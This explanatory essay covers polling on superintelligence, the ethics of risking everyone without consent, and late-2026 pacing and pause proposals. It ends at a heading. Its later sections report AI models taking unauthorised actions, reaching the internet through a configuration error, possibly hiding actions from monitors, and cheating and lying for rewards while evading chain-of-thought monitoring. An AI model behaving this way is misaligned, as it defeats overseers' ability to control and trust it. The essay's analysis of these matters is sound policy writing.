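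People can also like what AI does for them but dislike its effect on society. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 50 per cent of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but 57 per cent said it was bad for society (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Julie Durham, a 60-year-old from Georgia, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that she jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend. She also worries about where her conversations go and wants the government and AI companies to be accountable.

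People can use AI and oppose superintelligence without being inconsistent. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday is deciding whether it is worth using today. If she stopped, she would lose its help without delaying superintelligence. A commuter who drives to work can support limits on exhaust fumes for the same reason. Some people also use AI because their employer requires it.

AI subscriptions help pay for research on superintelligence, whatever the subscribers think of it. Frequent users are also more relaxed about advanced AI, and 39 per cent of daily users in Bryson Gillette's poll supported unrestricted development. Experience may have reassured them, or people who were already enthusiastic may use AI more. A single poll can't distinguish between these explanations, but Gallup's figures make it unlikely that using AI generally turns people into supporters.

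### How much the answers can bear

Few respondents know much about the subject. When Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge of what AI could already do, only 24 per cent got at least 12 of 16 answers right. Of these high scorers, 72 per cent opposed superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49 per cent of the lowest scorers. The test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured whether people had heard about the dangers. The gap therefore may not mean that informed people in general are more cautious. People who described themselves as experts were more open to unrestricted development.

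People often answer questions about things they have never considered, and their answers may not last. The polls also disagree about age, which is another reason for caution. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with age, from 41 per cent among voters under 35 to 73 per cent among those aged 65 or over. AP-NORC, Fox News and the ABC poll all found more worry or caution among the young. The polls asked different questions, and they also differed in how they found respondents. The AI Policy Institute relied on volunteers from online panels, while AP-NORC and ABC used panels recruited at random. Results from volunteer panels deserve less weight, especially for small groups.

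It also matters who sponsors a poll. The Future of Life Institute chose the questions for its poll and published it three days before releasing its call for a prohibition. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, told politicians that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", which is hard to reconcile with the CBS finding that very few want to stop it. Google has the opposite interest in the surveys it pays for. In these cases the spin is mostly in the summaries, so readers can guard against it by checking the questions. To its credit, the Future of Life Institute asked independent researchers to run more studies. AP-NORC and Pew have no stake in a ban, and their results on the speed of AI development are very close to the campaigners'.

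It would help to know what people think about superintelligence after they have learned more and debated it. In a deliberative poll, researchers question a random sample, give its members balanced material, let them discuss it with one another and with experts, and then question them again. A citizens' assembly also asks its members to agree on recommendations. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) had respondents read a briefing before answering a questionnaire about AI. The briefing covered AI's possible effect on economic growth and its use for misinformation, fake videos and data theft. But respondents who only read a briefing don't hear from other people who disagree with them. Comparing Bryson Gillette's high and low scorers doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because the high scorers were also older and better educated.

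### A survey that could settle it

The most useful survey would first ask whether humanity should ever build superintelligence. Respondents who did not answer "never" would then say what, if anything, should happen first, such as a fixed number of years passing, a scientific consensus on safety, or an agreement with China. This would separate the two groups within the 64 per cent.

It would also describe the downsides of each choice, and randomly chosen groups would read different versions. Some people would read that superintelligence carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, and others 5 or 20 per cent. Some would read that many people whom superintelligence could have saved would die because of a ten-year delay, and others that narrower medical AI would save most of them anyway. The versions would also differ on whether China would stop too. With about 1,600 people per version, researchers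 could usually detect a difference of five percentage points between versions. They could also test Häggström's suspicion that the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent risk in return for living to 1,000.

An AI company and the Future of Life Institute should agree on the survey's wording beforehand, and neither should fund the survey. Interviewers would need to work in China, India and Europe as well as the United States, in local languages and in person where many people are offline. A random half of the sample would then deliberate for a few days, and everybody would answer again several months later. If most of those who had deliberated still said "never", even in the versions where delay led to deaths and China kept developing superintelligence, the critics would be right that people do not share the goal. If most moved to "yes, once it is safe", the public's disagreement with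 the companies would be about timing and proof of safety.

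## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf

Even if a good survey found that most people wanted superintelligence, that would not settle whether they had the right to accept the risk for everyone else. A gamble can be good for the people it affects and still be wrong to take without asking them. For example, someone who bets a friend's savings without permission wrongs the friend, even if the odds are excellent and the bet wins.

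### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Altman, who was about to decide whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5.

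Häggström thinks Altman has a stronger duty of restraint than the taxi driver for three reasons: nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, far more is at stake, and the driver at least asks. The second reason is less clear than he suggests, because the possible benefits are larger too. A passenger having a heart attack might want the driver to jump the bridge, but the driver would still have to ask the other people in the car.

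Häggström's essay is dated the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, and no catastrophe followed the release. That is weak evidence of safety, since a model with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe would still be harmless 19 times in 20. The risk also accumulates with each release. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction for AI development to continue, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". If every new model from every company carried a 2 per cent risk, the chance of extinction would pass 50 per cent after 35 releases. Any permission would therefore have to cover the total risk from all models, not the risk from each one separately.

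Häggström asks for collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He does not think everyone must agree. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse, but giving every person on Earth a veto over superintelligence would amount to a ban, and the same rule would have stopped most of the technology that made people richer. In his later reply to Bostrom, he calls consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" a reasonable minimum. If 60 per cent agreed, more than three billion people would still face a risk they had not accepted.

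### Why driving does not need everyone's permission

Requiring everyone's consent is a problem because a right never to be put at risk would rule out all ordinary activities. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) calls this the "Paralysis Problem." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a town where any resident could forbid anyone else to drive. A moral theory has to permit some risks, such as driving, without permitting all of them.

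One approach is to multiply each possible benefit and harm by its probability and choose the action with the best total. This easily permits driving, but it gives consent no weight of its own and ignores how the risk is shared. By this method, it is better to expose one person to a 90 per cent chance of death than a hundred people to a 1 per cent chance each, because the first kills 0.9 people on average and the second kills one. A 5 per cent chance of killing 8.2 billion people means 410 million deaths on average, and gains that outweighed those deaths would justify the risk, whoever received them.

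*Suicidal Compassion*, a 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, claims that a large fraction of people involved in AI development lean towards utilitarianism. If so, many of the people now deciding whether to accept the risk lean towards a view in which asking permission matters only for its effects.

Other philosophers start from a right not to be put in danger. Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points out that playing Russian roulette on a sleeping man violates his rights even if the gun does not fire. Making toast also creates a tiny risk of a fire that kills a neighbour, but the neighbour has no right to forbid it. An obvious way to distinguish the two cases is that people have a right only against risks above some threshold.

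Smith shows that a threshold fails. Suppose the player first picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The risk is now one in 600,000, but it would still be outrageous to pull the trigger for fun. A threshold also treats risks to large groups too lightly. If someone pours poison into a river and gives each of a million people downstream only a one in a million chance of harm, the chance of harming at least one of them is about 63 per cent.

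Smith proposes separating how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A toaster has to malfunction to burn down a house, but a loaded revolver can kill someone while working as designed. Superintelligence currently looks more like the revolver. Developers do not know how to reliably give an AI the aims they intend, so a catastrophe would not require an unusual malfunction.

According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an action is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only individuals' reasons for rejecting a principle count, so the small pleasures of millions cannot together outweigh one person's death. But a person cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

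*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) applies this to Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing aeroplane. Ten million people live under flight paths as he does, each with a one in a million chance of such an injury. Some contractualists judge the risk before anyone is hurt, when each person's chance of injury is too small to justify grounding all aircraft. Others object that somebody will almost certainly be maimed, and that this person's loss is greater than the inconvenience to any passenger of not flying. Their objection seems to forbid flying, but Endörfer argues that it need not if victims receive proper compensation.

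This theory does not fit superintelligence well. Endörfer counts a harm in full only when it is almost certain that at least one person will suffer it, and suggests that less likely harms may count for less. A 5 per cent chance that everybody dies falls far short of that threshold, so the version of contractualism that is stricter about flying could be more lenient about extinction. This strange result suggests that a theory designed for routine accidents needs changing before anyone applies it to superintelligence.

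Compensation would not help either, because nobody would be left to receive it. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that people should not impose risks of harm that they could not realistically repair, which would rule out risking extinction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a more practical answer, based on fair exchange. I may expose you to the danger of my driving because you may do the same to me, and we both gain from living in a society with cars. No such exchange exists yet for superintelligence. A few companies create the risk, everyone bears it, and nobody has guaranteed that everyone will share the benefits.

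### A healthy 20-year-old and a dying 80-year-old

Suppose a woman of 20 can expect to live another 60 years and a sick man of 80 has one year left. A superintelligence launched today has a 5 per cent chance of killing them both, but if it works, each will live another 100 years. If the developers waited ten years, the risk would fall to 1 per cent, but the man would die during the wait and the woman would have about a 0.7 per cent chance of dying. All of these numbers are invented except the 0.7 per cent, which comes from the death rates of healthy young people that Bostrom uses.

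| | Woman of 20 | Man of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average years left if nobody ever launches | 60 | 1 |
| Average years left with a launch today | 95 | 95 |
| Average years left with a launch in ten years | 108 | 1 |
| Highest risk worth taking, now or never | 40% | 99% |

Both of them gain on average from launching today instead of never, but if the launch is delayed, she gains 13 more years and he loses 94. The total number of years is higher with an immediate launch only if there is at least one person like him for every seven like her. On Barnett's figures, about one person in twelve would die during a ten-year pause. If those people were like him and everyone else were like her, waiting would be better overall.

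Under a theory of rights, the man may accept the risk for himself but not for her. Contractualism may favour him, because it compares individuals and his loss from waiting is much greater than hers from launching. One dying man's claim could outweigh the claims of billions of healthy people. But if we count her possible death in full instead of multiplying it by 5 per cent, her loss is about as large as his. So the theories disagree about when to launch, and the answer depends partly on how a theory treats unlikely deaths.

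Some philosophers would ask what both people would choose if neither knew which of them they were. John Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anybody and maximise the average result. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. But real people know how old they are. Häggström objects to claiming that people would favour the gamble if they understood their own interests, and calls this paternalism. A surgeon may presume that an unconscious patient wants to live, but the people at risk from superintelligence can say what they want.

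Bostrom thinks the 80-year-old man deserves extra weight if we give priority to people whose whole lives will be short. If medicine keeps improving, today's children in rich countries can expect to live longer than he will, and today's centenarians already have. By Bostrom's reckoning, people of about 80 may end up with the shortest lives of anyone now alive in those countries.

Poor people also have more to gain from an early launch, if they receive the benefits. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might win disproportionate profits and glory. The people with the most influence over the launch date therefore have reasons to hurry that a farmer in Malawi does not share. His poverty does little to justify their hurry unless he has some claim on the results.

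### Replies to the demand for consent

Those who want to go ahead can reply that nobody consented to the deaths that delaying superintelligence would cause. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker adds that we risk other people's lives whenever we drive to work or talk to someone while carrying flu, so creating a risk of death cannot be wrong in itself.

Driving shows that a risk can be acceptable without everyone's consent, and Decker is right that ordinary life would be impossible otherwise. But driving also shows that somebody other than the driver should set the limits. Legislatures set speed limits, require licences and insurance, and punish people who drive drunk.

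The argument that people will die while we wait is stronger against a government ban than against a company that chooses not to build. The company leaves people to die of diseases it did not cause, but the government stops everyone else from attempting a possible rescue, so it needs authority for that too. Still, a government that regrets a ban can lift it for everyone still alive, while nobody can undo a launch that kills us all. That is a good reason to wait while people decide, but not to postpone the decision forever, because the deaths during each year of delay can't be undone either.

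A second reply is that healthy people who refuse the gamble impose their refusal on the sick. This is true, and it makes the comparison with surgery misleading. A patient can normally choose a dangerous operation because it endangers only him. If the operation had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone else in the hospital, the other patients would need a say. But a simple vote would also be unfair, since people who are about to die are always a minority. The majority could owe them something for the delay, such as much more funding for medical research and faster access to experimental drugs.

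Another reply is that nobody voted on electricity, cars or the internet. But people could correct those technologies after seeing the damage, as engineers did when air bags injured people in accidents. That would be impossible if a superintelligence killed everyone.

Voters have also stopped a technology before it started. In 1978 Austrians narrowly voted against opening a nuclear power station that had already been built, and it never produced any power. The closest precedent for risking everyone's life is the first nuclear test. Physicists wrote a reassuring report on whether it could ignite the atmosphere, but ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The public did not vote on the test, and a vote was hardly possible for a secret wartime project. Superintelligence is not a secret, so its developers cannot use secrecy as an excuse for avoiding a vote.

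People do not give permission by using AI either. In *Objection 1* (2024), Sigal Samuel argues that consent has to be informed and that using a chatbot is not the same as consenting. Even a fully informed user could accept the risk only for herself, not for other people.

### Who could give permission

*The Right to AI* (2025) draws on a common principle of democratic theory, that people affected by a public decision should have some part in making it. Applied to building superintelligent AI, this principle gives everyone on Earth a say, but it does not specify what kind.

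*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) collects several tests of legitimate authority. Rawls holds that power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Thomas Christiano thinks institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise. Hélène Landemore argues that a varied group of people deliberating together can make better decisions than individual experts. Daniel Viehoff holds that one can admit that experts know more and still deny that this entitles them to rule. Viehoff's point matters most here, because AI developers probably know more about their systems than anyone else.

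National legislatures are the most obvious candidates to accept the risk for everyone. Stuart Russell told AFP that governments were failing completely in their duty if they let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). The US Congress could forbid or license the work of most leading developers, and American voters elect its members and can remove them. But only about 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, so Congress's approval could not count as everyone's.

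A treaty would bring in other countries. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would begin with the United States and China, which together have about a fifth of the world's population. Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out, so their government's signature would be weaker evidence of what they want. The signature would still be worth having, because a treaty can restrain developers even where it does not express the public's consent.

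Referendums come closest to what Häggström asks for. But if every adult in the world had one vote, superintelligence could win a large majority even if every American voted against it. Switzerland deals with a similar problem by requiring constitutional changes to win a majority of both voters and cantons. A global referendum could require a majority of all voters and a majority in most countries. A yes-or-no question would also leave out conditions many voters care about, such as how safe the system has to be.

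Citizens' assemblies could work on those conditions. Their members are chosen by lot, so old, sick and poor people would have seats roughly in proportion to their numbers. They would also all have time to question experts. But several hundred unelected people cannot accept a risk of death on behalf of eight billion. They would be better at drafting a proposal for voters or legislatures to approve.

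A process can involve the public without being democratic. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) accepts voting, choosing people by lot and deliberation as suitable methods if organisers use them properly. But it cites an argument by Schuster and Kilov that no current proposal for letting the public choose an AI's values is democratic. Deciding whether to build superintelligence would need at least as much care.

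The best arrangement would probably combine these methods. An assembly could recommend a maximum total risk and rules for sharing the benefits. National votes could approve or reject the package, and a treaty could enforce it. Someone independent of the companies would have to judge whether a proposed system stayed within the limit. That judgement would be the weakest part of the arrangement, because experts' estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to near certainty. Voters cannot give informed consent to a 1 per cent risk if the true risk might be 30 per cent. They could still make approval depend on evidence that does not yet exist, which Häggström thinks developers should have to supply.

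### People who would have no vote

Future people cannot take part in the decision, although a catastrophe would prevent them from ever existing. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations and can make recommendations to public bodies but cannot overrule them. A similar representative could take part in decisions about superintelligence, but giving that person a veto would be harder to justify. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* implies that someone who cared only about the far future would keep vetoing development as long as waiting reduced the risk even slightly, however many living people died in the meantime.

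Countries without frontier developers have governments to speak for them, but those governments have little power over the companies. Their people face the same chance of extinction as Californians and may get the benefits later, or never. To make the exchange fairer, these countries could ask for a treaty that gives them a vote on the limits and an enforceable right to the medicines and wealth that a successful superintelligence produced. Without that right, a poor country that agreed to an early launch would be taking a large risk with no guarantee of the benefits.

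### What developers have done

Altman has long said that the public should decide. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI planned to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he were not involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. In a later interview quoted in The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*, he suggested that representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions could write a document setting out what AI systems should and should not do. That would give governments control over how the systems behave, but it would not give the public a say in whether to build them.

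The elected board was never created. In *Sam Altman, then and now*, the psychologist Gary Marcus contrasts the promise with the safety committee OpenAI announced in May 2024, whose members included Altman. The Truthdig opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* calls the promise a lie. An abandoned plan does not prove that Altman never meant it, and emails from OpenAI's early years suggest that he and his co-founders changed their minds about many things.

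Truthdig also claims, too strongly, that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked for the public's opinions. In 2023 OpenAI paid for ten experiments in public decision-making about AI, and Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help write principles for a model. But these projects were about how AI should behave, and neither company promised to stop if the participants did not want superintelligence.

In its post of 30 November 2026, OpenAI calls the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence "one that society must answer". But it proposes that developers set the limits through standards they agree among themselves, and it does not mention a vote or name a public body that would set them. These standards could make AI safer, and OpenAI has published some of its own measurements to help create them. However, competing companies would still be answering a question that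 OpenAI says belongs to society.

Altman has also become wary that people frightened of AI will put it under the control of a few. In August he said that people should "deeply control the future", but he warned against giving up a lot of liberty for safety, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026). His fear is reasonable, and it applies to companies as well as governments. If Altman wants people to control the future without giving regulators too much power, OpenAI could promise not to train a superintelligence until legislatures or voters in many countries had approved it. Rivals might go ahead anyway, but OpenAI could make its promise depend on rivals making the same one, as it already wants to do with safety standards.

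## What each position implies for whether to proceed

A person can accept any of the main arguments about superintelligence and still not know whether companies should keep developing it this year. Most of the arguments allow some delay if it lowers the risk enough, so the decision depends partly on how much safer a year of waiting would make superintelligence. The main proposals of late 2026 differ on this.

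### The proposals of September to December 2026

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), in June 2026 Anthropic said only that the world would benefit from being able to slow AI development down or halt it for a while. By September, leaders at both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted some kind of slowdown.

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while working on a problem. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning in training, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad aims there. But the method is getting less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers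 do have to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their reasoning and can solve more problems without writing it out.

Pachocki wants safety standards that a company must meet before it develops stronger models, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until those standards exist. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI that others build.

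Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* six days later. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps, and companies would keep training models throughout. First, each company would give independent evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

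In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block models that posed an unacceptable risk. The most novel principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. He compares this limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

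OpenAI prefers to limit capability itself. On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they can understand and monitor AI better. He would set that level partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word or part of a word. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, and the company expects more "transformative" abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

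If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 per cent, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47 per cent. The range that worries OpenAI begins at about 50 per cent. Small improvements in prediction can therefore accompany large changes in ability, and a limit would work only if developers measured those improvements precisely. OpenAI's figures come from tests on its own internal code, which other companies do not have. Pachocki also admits that training a model to reason makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still build something much more dangerous. For this reason, OpenAI wants to use other tests too.

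Altman and Brockman adopted the idea in their post of 30 November. OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal restrains no one until developers agree on a number.

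The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks both companies are asking for too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the group's response to Amodei, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious. Lifland thinks the United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

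The group described one such deal in July in *AI 2040: Plan A*. It centers on a joint system of AI regulation with China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, Reed says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale because it needs world leaders to set aside politics and greed. He also notes that it would pause frontier development for only a couple of years, and that existing AI could drive economic growth in the meantime.

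Two other positions fall on either side of Amodei's. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks companies should probably slow down now. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, doubt that anyone yet knows how much automated research will speed AI up, and are not certain that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks. They want the government to prepare now and slow the riskiest research only if AI passes a danger threshold set in advance.

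### What would change each side's course

| Who | Advice now | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | Continue | No stated condition |
| Fist and colleagues | Continue, but prepare to pace | Automated AI research passes a danger threshold |
| Amodei | Pace | He would stop if he came to believe AI could not be built safely |
| OpenAI | Cap | Raise the cap as safeguards improve, but "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control |
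| Christiano | Slow down | Security, governance and risk management are ready |
| AI Futures Project | Pause and negotiate | Resume slowly if talks fail and China seems determined to race |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibit | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Stop AI | Prohibit for ever | Nothing |

An outsider would find it hard to tell whether some of these conditions had been met. Amodei has not named a test result that would change his mind. Altman and Brockman's promise depends on what counts as surrendering control, which people might do gradually without deciding to. The AI Futures Project would need to judge the intentions of China's leaders, and a hasty judgement would restart the race.

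Pachocki's condition could become the easiest to check. He suggests that developers might have to invent a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring before they pass the limit, and independent researchers could test whether it catches models that misbehave. The companies would still have to act on the results. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had not yet proposed its limits, but a company that took the new proposal seriously would have to hold back a model that crossed a threshold if testers could not determine whether it was safe.

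### The pauses

The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have already briefly paused some of their training. In August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then revealed it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions.

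OpenAI paused frontier AI training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Later in October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in an earlier review, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

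Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to at least January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones, with an exception for safety work.

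Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can confirm when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. In October, Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the November announcement was only partly new. The author still believes that some part of the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by publishing the dates, if Anthropic gave them enough access.

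These pauses fixed real problems, and neither company has lost its place at the frontier because of them. But Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and PYMNTS describes Meta as speeding up while OpenAI slowed down. Companies may also loosen their rules when others do. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

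### How Washington and Beijing responded

The Trump administration rejected a slowdown two days after Pachocki's essay appeared. "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, according to Axios. His reason would no longer apply if China did pause, so it is odd that he treats China's answer as known.

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) lists the accord's four measures. Each company should control and monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee make sure problems get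 fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors.

Amodei signed the accord and welcomes it as support for outside evaluation. That is a fair reading of the part about auditors, and the accord also says it may make sense to turn its measures into law. But none of the four measures would slow AI development.

Beijing's known response comes mostly through state media. Alberto reports that Global Times accused Amodei of defending American dominance and complained that his plan would shut China out of global AI governance. Earlier in 2026, China's top diplomat had said that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation. So China seems, at least in public, to want a part in writing the rules, and Plan A's joint regulator would offer one. Amodei's plan offers talks while tightening chip controls,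 which Beijing would find harder to accept.

An agreement could also fail after everyone had signed it. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect when there were five recognised nuclear powers. Four more countries have acquired the bomb since. The article credits American military protection, more than the treaty, with persuading allies to do without nuclear weapons. Four in more than half a century is still a small number for such a useful weapon. But a single country that cheated and lost control of a superintelligence could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a treaty on superintelligence would need much stricter inspections than the nuclear one has.

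Bills in Congress range from chip controls to the pause and permanent ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose. Another bill, from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop construction of additional AI computing power in the United States and related exports. Amodei supports three narrower bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also wants any federal safety law to let states go further in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that the Democrats' victories in the November elections could bring new efforts to pass safety rules, but that Trump opposes broad restrictions. A bill would need his signature or a two-thirds majority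 in both houses to become law.

Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to giving the government this power at all. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. The worry is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to the present arrangement, in which a few executives decide and voters cannot remove them.

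### How much safety a year buys

Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can do both, so he calls them "an almost endless gold mine" for research. He therefore thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

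Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even if AI helps them.

These views conflict less than they seem to. The table starts from Christiano's estimate of about a 50% risk and shows how that risk would fall if safety work removed a constant share of what remained each year, as in Bostrom's model. The three rates are only illustrations.

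| Remaining risk removed each year | Risk after one year | Risk after two years | Time until the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 40.5% | 37 years |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 5.6 years |
| 90% | 5% | 0.5% | 1.7 years |

In the middle row, Amodei and Lifland are both right. Two years would cut the risk by three-quarters, which is a great reduction, but making the risk small would take more than five years. They disagree about the facts only if Amodei expects a year or two to make the risk very small, as in the bottom row. He did write in November that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough.

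Some evidence suggests that safety work can progress quickly. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, partly because of methods the company had worked on for a long time. OpenAI's 11-day pause also produced a list of repairs. But those repairs were to computer security, where engineers can find a hole and patch it, so they are little evidence of how quickly researchers can learn to give a model good aims.

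The evidence on aims is worse. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers punish the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Pachocki says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's values carry over to new situations, and he doubts they will find one soon without help from more powerful AI. The best tool for checking on models is also becoming less reliable. This evidence makes the top row of the table look more plausible than the bottom one, at least for now.

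Neither Amodei nor Lifland measures how fast the risk falls. The AI Futures Project has a detailed model of how quickly AI capabilities will arrive, but its claim about how many years alignment needs is a judgement, like Amodei's.

One problem with a complete halt, which Pachocki raises, is that the most useful safety methods so far, including chain-of-thought monitoring, came out of work that also made AI more capable. Researchers who could study only today's models might make slower progress on safety. But Amodei himself describes these models as an almost endless gold mine, which weakens the objection. If he is right, researchers would still have more to learn from them after two years, and a longer pause would remain useful.

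### How much delay the proposals would buy

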